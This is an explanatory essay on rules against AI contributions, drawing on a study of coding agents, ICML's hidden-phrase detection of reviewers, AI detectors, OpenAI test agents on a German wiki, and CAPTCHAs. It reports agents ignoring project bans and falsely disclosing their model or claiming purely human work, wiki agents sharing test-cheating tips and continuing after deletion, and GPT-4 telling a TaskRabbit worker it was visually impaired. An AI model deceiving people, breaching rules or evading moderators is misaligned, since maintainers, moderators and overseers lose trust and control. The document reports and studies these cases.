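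The agents worked under four conditions. In the native condition, they had the project exactly as its maintainers left it. In the reminder condition, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent to comply with the project's AI policy. They put it in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding tools load when they start. In the quote condition, they copied the rule itself into that file. In the feedback condition, an agent that had broken the rule in a native run got one message that named the clause and asked it to correct its submission.

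Software checked what it could from the logs, such as whether a check had run. A language model judged the rest against written criteria and had to cite evidence from the log for each answer. Under a ban, an agent passed only if it declined and gave the ban as its reason, so failing to fix the bug did not count as refusing. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, and in every case it had failed to solve the task or given up.

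### Agents rarely open the rules

Unaided agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting projects whose rule was already in a file that the tool loads automatically. In 242 of the 248 breaches by unaided agents, the agent had never opened the policy. So if Dana puts a ban in her contribution guide, a stranger's agent will almost certainly send its fix without having seen the ban. A human newcomer might check the guide out of politeness or fear of embarrassment, but an agent with an issue to fix usually won't.

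Reading the rule did not ensure that an agent complied with it. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent complied. The figures after one correction include runs in which the agent complied at the first attempt.

| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI contributions | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
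| | After one correction | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclose AI use | Unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| | Rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| | After one correction | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Run the required checks | Unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| | Rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| | After one correction | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Leave a step to a person | Unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
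| | After one correction | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these figures come from 25 to 30 runs, and the figures for leaving a step to a person come from only nine or ten. With so few runs, an agent that never refused in 30 could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 12%.

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that agents never refused under any condition, which slightly overstates their results. GPT-5.5 refused once in 30 runs after the reminder and three times when the ban was quoted. After a correction, three of the four agents withdrew some of their work, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so most often, in seven of 30 runs. Still, agents almost never refused without a correction, and corrections failed far more often than they worked.

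Disclosure improved much more. Quoting the rule raised it to at least 60% for three agents, and a correction took two of them above 95%. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse because it often made a false disclosure. Both it and DeepSeek's model sometimes signed their pull requests as Claude, a competitor's product. In other runs, agents ticked a box in the project's template declaring the work purely human. A maintainer who checked only whether a disclosure was present would have accepted the wrong model name and had no reason to question the claim of human work. To prevent the misnaming, Yang and colleagues suggest that the coding tool could write the disclosure instead of the model, since the tool can identify which model it is running.

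The reminder and the quoted rule barely changed how often agents ran the required tests, but one correcting message afterwards raised every agent's rate to 90% or more. This helps projects because a simple bot can notice a missing test result and send the message.

### Why agents keep their work

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference between instructions that extend existing work, such as running a test or adding a line of disclosure, and instructions that undo it, such as withdrawing a patch. They suspect that developers reward coding agents for finishing tasks and never for deciding to stop, so an agent treats "do not contribute here" as a failure. This would explain why a ban had so little effect even when the agent had its exact wording. They propose to test this hypothesis by training an agent with a reward for justified refusals.

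They also argue that more capable models resist withdrawal more, but their evidence is thin. GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 runs and the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex in two, and they treat a difference of one or two runs as noise. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent that refused before anyone corrected it.

The ban tests counted a finished patch with a filled-in description as a submission, although the agents worked in a sealed copy of the project. A project's ban covers what people send to it, not changes they make to their own copies. An agent that wrote the patch and then warned its user not to send it would have respected the ban in practice, but would probably have failed the test. Few if any of the agents seem to have done this, since in most of their breaches they had not read the policy. Still, the refusal figures may overstate how often a banned patch would reach a maintainer, because some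 users would decide not to send it.

The results cover four agents, one wording of each rule and simple bugs. Each run ended when the agent finished, so nobody knows how these agents would have responded to an irritated maintainer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and the results should not be applied to them without a new test. The refusal figures might change quickly if a company trained its agents to respect bans.

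For now, Yang and colleagues advise projects that want a ban to enforce it outside the agent. A project could use an automatic test to block banned work from being merged, require a person to review every change, or run a bot that closes AI-written pull requests. A required review is easy to set up, but it takes up the maintainer's time, which the ban was supposed to save. The test and the bot work only if the project can recognise AI work.

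Some agents know the rule and break it anyway, as TomWikiAssist admitted doing on Wikipedia. In many cases, the person in charge of the agent is the one who breaks the rule.

### Reviewers who had agreed not to use AI

The best evidence about people comes from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which handled more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers in 2026. Its organisers surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. Of the 74 who answered the second survey, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on language models in reviewing, and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that a single rule, whether it banned or allowed the models, would alienate a large group.

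The organisers therefore offered two policies. Under Policy A, reviewers could not use language models, apart from incidental use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under Policy B, they could use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could insist on Policy A for their papers if they were willing to follow it as reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that the organisers put nobody under Policy A who strongly preferred Policy B, so the reviewers bound by the ban had either chosen it or said that they didn't mind.

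The organisers then checked for breaches by hiding an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper. The instruction, invisible to a human reader, told a language model to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were chosen at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a model and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing them.

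This caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. A person checked every case, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden instruction. The organisers deleted the reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Each submission had to name one of its authors as a reviewer, and the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because that person had broken Policy A. One version of the organisers' post attributes these rejections to 398 reviewers, and the other to all 506. The lower number is more plausible, since one author can be the named reviewer for several papers.

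### Why the count is too low

Agarwal and colleagues say that the method is easy to get round and may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". A reviewer could find the instruction and remove it, or rewrite the model's answer. Models also didn't always follow the instruction. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models included the phrases more than 80% of the time, so the method could still miss a sizeable share of careless reviewers. A reviewer who used a model only to explain a theorem would have broken Policy A without leaving any trace in the review.

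In an anonymous survey after the event, 22.5% of the responding Policy A reviewers said they had used a language model anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The hidden phrases caught 506 people, about 3% of all reviewers. The organisers' post doesn't say how many reviewers worked under Policy A, but the 506 would be about 6% of that group if it included half of all reviewers, and about 9% if it included a third. The hidden phrases therefore probably caught well under half of the people who broke the rule. The comparison is rough, because only 1,486 people answered the survey, and they may differ from those who didn't.

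The milder rule, Policy B, did no better. Of its reviewers who answered, 36.5% admitted at least one use that it expressly forbade. The organisers could not detect these uses because a hidden phrase proves only that a model read the paper, which Policy B allowed. Agarwal and colleagues had foreseen this problem in 2025, noting that allowing models to polish reviews would rule out certain detection tools. A complete ban is easier to police than a rule that allows some uses and forbids others.

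The organisers had also assigned some reviewers to a policy at random to compare outcomes. The policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under Policy B were 5.5 to 7% longer. Using a model could still affect a review. Many people in both groups ignored their instructions, so the groups' actual use of models differed less than the rules did, which would shrink any measured effect.

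### Why ICML could trust its detector

The hidden phrases almost never lead to a false accusation. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), whose method ICML adapted, point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a careless version could wrongly flag a reviewer who uses many of the candidate phrases in ordinary writing, since one of them might be the hidden one by coincidence. Drawing the phrase at random, independently of the paper and of anything the reviewer does, protects against this.

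Suppose an honest review contains 50 of the 170,000 phrases, which is a high estimate. The chance that the first hidden phrase is among them is 50 in 170,000, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 49 in 169,999. The chance of both appearing is therefore about one in 12 million. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, so even if all of them were honest and contained 50 of the phrases, the chance of any false match would be less than one in 100.

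It is doubtful that the method will keep working. Reviewers knew about it for nearly the whole review period, and by next year careless ones may have learned to copy the text without the hidden part. Hidden instructions are also a standard way to attack AI systems, so developers are training models to ignore them, and the detector weakens as they succeed. On the other hand, the organisers caught 506 people even though the trick was public, and the rejection of 497 papers gives reviewers a reason to be careful. Having to remove hidden text and rewrite the answer also reduces the time a reviewer saves.

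Few other institutions can copy the method, because it depends on ICML supplying the document that the reviewer has to read. A forum moderator or a maintainer usually sees only the finished answer or patch.

### How a good detector accuses innocent people

A detector that checks finished text looks for statistical signs of a model's writing, but people sometimes write that way too. The number of people it wrongly flags depends on the base rate, the share of AI text among the posts it checks.

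Suppose a question-and-answer site receives 10,000 answers a week, 200 of them written by a language model. Its detector flags 90% of the AI answers and wrongly flags 3% of the human ones. These figures are invented, but a company would be happy to advertise such accuracy. The detector would flag 180 AI answers and 294 human ones, so 62% of the flagged answers would come from people who did nothing wrong.

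If half of the answers came from a model, the same detector would flag 4,500 AI answers and 150 human ones, so only about 3% of its flags would be wrong. If a share *p* of posts are AI-written, and the detector flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of human posts, the share of flagged posts that people wrote is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*). With this detector's rates, most flags are wrong whenever fewer than about 3.2% of posts are AI-written. A moderator who doesn't know *p* therefore can't tell whether a flagged post probably broke the rules.

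Active members run the greatest risk of being falsely accused. If detection errors are independent, someone who writes 50 honest answers, each with a 3% chance of being flagged, has a 78% chance of at least one false accusation. If the errors instead come from a person's habitual style, the detector will flag that person repeatedly, and the repeated flags will look like proof to a moderator.

Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. At the end of May 2023 the company that runs the site told its volunteer moderators to stop, in nearly all cases, removing posts or suspending users because the writing seemed to come from AI. The company argued that moderators, using detectors and their own judgement, were accusing too many innocent people and driving away good contributors. The moderators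 replied that they had not relied on detectors alone, and that the company's private instructions were stricter than the version it had published. In June many of them went on strike, and spam and low-quality posts piled up.

The strike ended in August, when the company agreed that moderators could act again on certain kinds of evidence. Neither side could settle the original disagreement, because no one had a reliable way to find out how many of the suspected posts were AI-written. The company's fear was reasonable if AI answers were rare among the posts that moderators looked at. But moderators were probably looking at a much more suspicious group than a random sample, such as posts from new accounts that had published several long answers within minutes. AI answers would be far more common in that group, so the same signs would be much better evidence.

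The usual solution is to treat a detector's flag as a reason to investigate, as ICLR's organisers do, and to act only on firmer evidence. If moderators on the imagined site found hard evidence, such as an invented function, in half of the flagged AI answers and in none of the human ones, they would remove 90 answers and accuse nobody falsely. But they would have to inspect 474 flagged answers, and 110 AI answers would stay up.

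### What maintainers go on

Maintainers who mark pull requests as slop face the same problem, usually without a detector. Raskin and colleagues collected flagged pull requests from GitHub and read the 1,779 that remained after seven had disappeared. For each, they recorded whether the sender had disclosed AI use and why the maintainer had objected.

Only 13.9% of the senders had disclosed AI use when they submitted, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked, so maintainers usually identified AI work without the sender's help. These figures don't measure how often contributors obey disclosure rules, because many projects have no such rule and the sample includes only work that maintainers disliked enough to label. It leaves out contributors who disclosed AI use and sent good patches.

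The reasons maintainers gave seldom proved AI use. In seven cases they pointed to a definite trace, such as a commit signed by an AI tool. In 117 they said only that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave that reason in another 54. In 439 cases, about a quarter, maintainers gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues' abstract describes this as "most", but it is the largest single group, not a majority. Two projects account for 339 of these unexplained cases, and outside them the share is about a tenth.

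Many of the other reasons had nothing to do with who wrote the code and would also be good grounds for rejecting a human's work. Maintainers cited changes that made no sense (122 cases), changes with no value to the project (92), duplicates of other pull requests (76) and missing evidence of testing (67). Maintainers can check for these problems. The sender can also check a claim that a patch duplicates another, but someone accused of sounding like a machine has no way to answer.

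Only 4.1% of senders protested. Raskin and colleagues treat this as some reassurance that maintainers were mostly right, and it probably is, since people who had written a patch by hand would tend to object. However, a newcomer whose first contribution is labeled "slop" and closed within six hours may leave without protesting. Some protests included denials of any AI use, and nobody has established how many of those denials were true.

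### Agents that nobody sent to the site

The rules discussed so far assume that someone decided to take part. In several cases in 2026, no one appears to have made that decision.

The largest case involved DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language wiki about programming that anyone could edit. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits there over about two months. The agents, which OpenAI was testing, used the wiki as a message board to share tips on the tests, including ways to cheat. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, some of the agents tried to continue out of sight.

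Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis in this way, but only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records after reading about such cases and published its findings on 5 October. Muncaster (2026) summarises them in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*. OpenAI's agents had made test edits in areas that readers don't see, tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service, and changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to misuse it too. They had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. The foundation found no sign that agents had taken private data or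 used its sites to coordinate. Greig (2026) notes in *Wikimedia Foundation* that nobody had put these agents through Wikipedia's approval procedure for bots.

The procedure could hardly have worked here, because it assumes an operator who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia. OpenAI was running tests and, as far as anyone has shown, did not want to edit an encyclopedia or a programming wiki, so its employees had no reason to read the policy and file a request. A graded scheme that rewards operators for declaring their agents has the same gap, because operators can't declare agents they don't know are there.

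The rule still matters once somebody identifies the operator, because the operator has far more control over the agents than the site does. DseWiki's volunteer moderators could delete pages, but the agents found ways round them. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI came to the wiki, which the researchers take as a sign that employees had noticed and shut the agents down.

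Identifying the operator is the difficult part. On DseWiki it was unusually easy, because about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Axios reports that a group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, but can't link the activity on most of them to any company. Much of this is unconfirmed. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, complained of the effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity on its sites, even though the foundation has a security team. A single volunteer looking after a school wiki would probably not notice such activity, and would have nobody to contact if they did.

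That leaves the operator's willingness to report. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two for the worst. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, points out that the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines, but not for this kind of event. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report on the wiki incident from OpenAI, but has not said when. A report to a regulator may never reach the volunteers who have to clean up the site. OpenAI has since begun to publish incidents under its own framework, and Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI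 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, covers the first batch.

The Wikimedia Foundation says that AI companies should, at a minimum, run their systems so that website owners can easily identify them and choose how those systems interact with their sites. Signed requests could make much of this possible if the company's network, rather than the agent, signed everything the agent sends, including during tests. The agent then couldn't forget to identify itself. It could still hide by sending requests through someone else's service, as some agents seem to have been trying to do on Wikimedia's sites.

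## What happened to CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. It screens visitors before they can open an account or post, whereas ICML's hidden phrases and ordinary AI detectors look for a machine's work after it arrives. Website owners have used CAPTCHAs for more than 20 years, so these tests provide the longest record of what happens when people try to keep machines out and the machines keep improving.

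### A test built on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school for computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that voted for it thousands of times, and students at MIT wrote a rival one. MIT finished with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Bots caused a more serious problem for email providers by signing up for thousands of free accounts every minute.

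In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used these cases to argue for tests that only people could pass. The search engine AltaVista had already asked people to read slightly distorted characters, and Yahoo was using a distorted-word test that von Ahn's group had designed. The paper's new contribution was a definition of when such a test is secure.

The formal definition of a CAPTCHA uses three numbers. At least a share α of people must be able to pass the test more than a share β of the time. Any program that passes more often than η must be good enough to solve a hard AI problem, meaning one that no existing program solves and that researchers agree is difficult. With values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, at least nine people in ten must be able to pass more than 80% of the time, and a program that passes more than 10% of the time would be a research breakthrough.

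"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" (2003) called these tests a "win-win situation". Either nobody breaks the test and websites can tell people from machines, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful problem, such as reading distorted text. The paper required designers to publish the test's code, so that breaking it would take real progress rather than learning a secret.

When CAPTCHAs were introduced, many AI researchers already expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. But a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time it takes somebody to answer it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. Once a program learned to solve one kind of puzzle, website owners could switch to another. This works only while there is another puzzle that people find easy and machines find hard.

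### Words, pictures and background checks

Distorted-word tests began to fail the same year. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described a program that read 92% of the words in the kind of test Yahoo used, and 33% in a harder version. Designers responded with more distortion and with letters that ran together. In 2011 Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell tested 15 text schemes from popular websites and found 13 vulnerable. They counted a scheme as broken if a program solved at least 1% of its puzzles, because a bot can try thousands of times.

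For a while, the win-win idea worked better than its inventors had promised. In 2007, von Ahn's group launched reCAPTCHA, which asked visitors to type words from scanned books that software had failed to read. By proving they were human, visitors also helped digitise libraries. Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, and by 2014 it reported that its own software could read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy.

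Google then moved to a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Its software assessed visitors partly on their behaviour and browsing history. If the result was doubtful, it showed them a grid of photographs and asked them to, for example, pick every square containing a bus. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) reports that researchers used programs to solve 70.8% of these grids in 2016, and that another team's program solved 83.3% in 2020, taking about 20 seconds each.

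In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program solved 100% of reCAPTCHAv2 challenges. They had trained it on about 14,000 images of 13 kinds of object, and it could not recognise any other kind. Salman and Bicakci put its average accuracy per category at 75.7%, so the 100% figure was a little generous. A website could defeat such a program by adding a new kind of object, but only until somebody collected enough pictures of it. Plesner and colleagues also found that Google relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history to judge whether the visitor was human, so the pictures were already only part of the test.

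The third version of Google's reCAPTCHA, released in 2018, dropped the puzzle. It tracks how a visitor uses the site and gives the owner a score between 0 and 1, and the owner decides whether a low score leads to a refusal, an extra check or nothing. Von Ahn's group would not have called this a CAPTCHA, because it is secure only while abusers don't know which signals the software uses. Because the signals are secret, Google can change them without telling anyone, but an honest person with a low score can't find out why.

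### Paying people to solve them

A CAPTCHA can only test whether a person solved it, and an abuser can pay a person to do that. For *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko, Kanich and colleagues (2010) bought from eight services that sell this labour. Customers sent the image, a worker typed the answer, and it usually came back within 10 to 20 seconds. The services charged about $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles, and some workers, mostly in low-wage countries, earned as little as 50 cents per 1,000.

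Cheap labour limited what a CAPTCHA could cost an abuser long before AI could solve one, and it set the price that AI had to beat. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, draw on earlier measurements to put the price of human solving at 0.5 to 2 US cents a puzzle ($5 to $20 per 1,000), with 80 to 90% of answers correct. That price may be out of date, since it is above the cheapest prices of 2010. Salman and Bicakci list costs per 1,000 puzzles for two solvers built on large AI models, $24 for Halligan and $30 to $130 for Oedipus. Wang and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 could solve the puzzles it was good at for less than 10 cents each.

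So by 2025 a spammer gained little by replacing the workers with a general AI model. But an agent that meets a CAPTCHA halfway through an errand can try the puzzle itself at once. In a safety test before its release in 2023, when this was not yet possible, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment. Researchers had helped the model and carried out the browser steps, so it acted less independently than many reports suggested.

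### People against bots in 2023

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles et al. (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular websites, then compared their results with the best rates other researchers had published for bots.

| Test | People's time | People's accuracy | Bots' time | Bots' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9 to 15 seconds | 50 to 84% | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
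| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3 to 5 seconds | 71 to 85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA image grid | 15 to 26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha image grid | 18 to 32 seconds | 71 to 81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

The bots and the people did not solve the same puzzles under the same conditions, so small differences between them mean little. The difference on distorted text is too large to explain that way. A website that admitted only visitors who read the letters correctly would have turned away a larger share of people than of bots.

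Each of these bots was built for one kind of test, so website owners could still hope that a program trained to recognize buses would fail a jigsaw puzzle. General AI models removed most of that protection, because one model can read the instructions for a puzzle it has never seen and try to follow them.

### What general AI models can do

Since May 2025 researchers have published several tests of general models on CAPTCHAs. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 20 kinds of puzzle in a real browser. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, on 18 of the same kinds, but asked only for the answers. *MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the researchers had trained separately on each of 20 kinds of CAPTCHA.

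The tests from 2026 use newer models. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) introduced 27 kinds of puzzle designed to defeat agents and tested six models on them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) used new puzzles of the 20 kinds that Luo's group had used, and compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 with smaller open models. The most recent test, *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026), from 20 November, gave 125 puzzles about space and movement to 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

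| Test | Date | People | Best general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | May 2025 | 93.3% | 40.0% (o3) |
| Wu and colleagues | June 2025 | 85.5% | 64.3% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with training) |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | Not tested | 60.7% (GPT-5) |
| Liu and colleagues, new designs | February 2026 | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| Song and colleagues | June 2026 | Not tested | 90.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
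| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 94.1% | 69.2% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Ding and colleagues | November 2026 | 94.1% | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The figures for Wu's test are simple averages over its 20 kinds of puzzle. The rows can't be read as a single upward trend, because the puzzles differ in difficulty and the researchers did not always test the strongest models available at the time.

The 40% figure from May 2025 is out of date. Liu and colleagues found that by early 2026, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were passing some of the same kinds of puzzle 80 to 100% of the time, including "Bingo", in which the solver swaps two tiles to complete a line. Even a moderate pass rate is enough for an abuser if the website allows several tries. A model that passes 60% of the time has about a 94% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936).

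Ding and colleagues call the older tests "largely solved", which is true of many kinds of puzzle but not all. In Zhang's test, people counted the spots on a set of dice correctly 83% of the time, while the best system got 22.5% right. In Wu's test, the trained model beat people on seven of the 20 kinds of puzzle, including distorted words (98.5% to 84%), but it restored only 1.5% of jigsaws with swapped pieces, while people restored 80.5%. Such gaps can close quickly. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 restored 96.5% of the scrambled pictures in Song's test, though these had only one pair of tiles out of place and were probably easier.

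### Puzzles designed to defeat agents

Liu's 5.9% may overstate the defenders' recovery. The designers chose the puzzles partly by testing them on Gemini 3 Flash and discarding any kind that it solved 30% of the time or more, and almost any set chosen this way will look hard for similar models. Several of the puzzles also depend on motion or on clicking at the right moment. Ding and colleagues point out that agents usually see a page as a series of still screenshots, which can't convey motion or timing. An agent that fails these puzzles may be able to solve them once its makers let it see video.

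Ding and colleagues therefore left out time limits and kept everything that a solver needs visible on the screen. In one puzzle, the player steers a sofa round the corner of a corridor. GPT-6 Astra solved 85.3% of the puzzles that involve moving things and correcting mistakes, against 93.3% for people, but only 52% of those that involve following a scene over time. People were also more consistent, solving 84.8% of the puzzles in all three versions, against 58.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

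The 74.1% was measured with the model's thinking time set to medium. In a single run at the highest setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 83.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, rose from 29.6% at its lowest setting to 74.4%. The human figure also has a weakness, because it comes from three of the researchers, who had not built the puzzles but presumably knew what such puzzles are like.

Making puzzles harder has another problem, which goes back to the 2003 definition. A CAPTCHA needs a program that can generate endless new puzzles with their answers, because abusers could memorise a fixed set. The same program can generate training data for a model that solves the puzzles. Ding and colleagues used theirs to generate 55,000 worked examples and trained a small open model on them, which raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1%. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on their own puzzles and raised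 its score from 11.4% to 71.7%, higher than every commercial model in their test. A company can keep its generator secret, but then its test depends on the secrecy that von Ahn's group wanted to avoid.

Song and colleagues recorded how agents clicked and dragged while solving puzzles, and rejected right answers that came with implausible movements. On the eight kinds of puzzle where they could do this, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached only 45%. This seems a promising defence for now. But they report no results for people under the same rules, so we can't tell how many people with a tremor, an old trackpad or a screen reader would fail too.

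### Asking people to solve more

Von Ahn and colleagues proposed repeating tests that machines sometimes pass. If a program passes 10% of the time, it will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. They proved that enough repetition can separate people from machines almost perfectly, however small the gap between their pass rates. The number of repetitions needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long.

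In Ding's test, people solved a puzzle 94.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra solved one 74.1% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the shortest test that would admit at least 95% of people and refuse the model at least 95% of the time has 33 puzzles and allows four mistakes. People took about 33 seconds per puzzle, so a visitor would need about 18 minutes to open an account.

The real number would differ, because some puzzles are much harder for the model than others and a designer would choose those. On Liu's puzzles, people score 98.8% and the best model scores 5.9%, so a single puzzle nearly meets the same standard. CAPTCHAs were usable for so long because the gap between people and machines was wide. Once it narrows to 20 points, honest visitors have to spend more time solving repeated puzzles.

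### Who could not pass

Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that a colour-blind person might fail a test that depends on colours. Blind people could not pass a visual CAPTCHA at all unless the website offered an alternative, usually a recording of distorted speech. Bigham and Cavender (2009) tested these recordings with more than 150 blind and sighted people, and blind participants got 43% right at the first attempt. They then designed better controls for playing the recording while typing, which raised blind participants' success rate by 59%, to about 68%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from careless design, which website owners could have fixed.

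In 2010 Bursztein and colleagues found that people took about 28 seconds to solve an audio CAPTCHA and 10 seconds to solve an image CAPTCHA. When three people heard the same recording, all three agreed on the answer only 31% of the time.

Making the recordings clearer for people would also make them easier for software. In 2017 researchers at the University of Maryland reported that their program solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio challenges. Plain written questions would suit people who use screen readers better still, because a screen reader can read them aloud. In Wu's test, however, the trained model beat people on these too, by 98.5% to 97% on written arithmetic and by 97% to 86% on common-sense questions.

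The puzzles that still separate people from machines are becoming harder to make accessible. They depend on shadows, mirrors, folded boxes and objects passing behind each other, and a description good enough to help a blind visitor would often give away the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled users disproportionately and mention alternative formats as future work. A website that offers an alternative is only as secure as that alternative, so the owner has to choose between a weaker test and one that shuts some people out.

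Cloudflare estimated in 2021 that people collectively spend 500 years a day on CAPTCHAs, assuming that each of 4.6 billion internet users sees one every ten days and takes 32 seconds to solve it. The estimate is rough, and Cloudflare was about to offer a replacement, but even a tenth of that would be a lot of time.

### From puzzles to devices

Most of the replacements don't test the visitor's ability. Cloudflare's Turnstile, announced in 2022, checks in the background whether the visitor's browser behaves like a real one, and seldom asks the person to do more than tick a box. The same year, Apple introduced a system in which an iPhone or Mac proves to Apple that it is a genuine device with a signed-in account. Another company then issues a signed token, which the website accepts in place of a CAPTCHA without learning whose device it is.

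Such checks are quicker for most people and far easier for blind people, because there is nothing to solve. They also change the cost of posing as many visitors. A solved puzzle costs a cent or two, but a phone costs at least tens of dollars, and the companies issuing tokens can limit how many each device receives. People whose devices are old, unusual or altered may still have to solve a puzzle or may be denied access, and device makers gain a say in who can use the web.

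However, a genuine device doesn't prove that a person is using it. In July 2025 a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent posted screenshots of it ticking Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box and saying the step was necessary to prove it wasn't a bot. The check worked technically, since it was looking for crude automated browsers and the agent was using a real one. Only a check on the person, such as personhood credentials, would address this, and people can lend those too.

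### Why CAPTCHAs lasted

By the standard of the 2003 paper, most CAPTCHAs failed long ago. Programs could read the hardest distorted text by 2014, and paid workers could pass any test from the start. Yet Wang and colleagues report that more than ten million commercial websites use them. Most likely, owners wanted to make abuse expensive and could accept that some machines got through. Posting a million spam comments costs almost nothing per comment, but paying to have a CAPTCHA solved for each would add $1,000 at the lowest 2010 price, or $20,000 at 2 cents each. Website owners rarely publish how much abuse their CAPTCHAs stop, so the main evidence for this explanation is that they have kept them even though they annoy customers.

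The same price does little against an agent that does something expensive a few times. If each of the 200 libraries in Dana's case required a CAPTCHA that cost 2 cents to solve, the stranger's bill would rise only from 80 dollars to 84.

CAPTCHAs are a reason to expect that any rule that depends on machines being worse than people will weaken as machines improve. This applies to a maintainer's decision to reject a patch because it reads like a chatbot's, and it would apply to a forum that asked newcomers to write a thoughtful introduction. CAPTCHAs are a much poorer guide to rules that don't depend on such a gap. A cap of two open pull requests limits a skilled agent as much as a clumsy one, and a sign-off gives maintainers someone to contact regardless of the code's quality.

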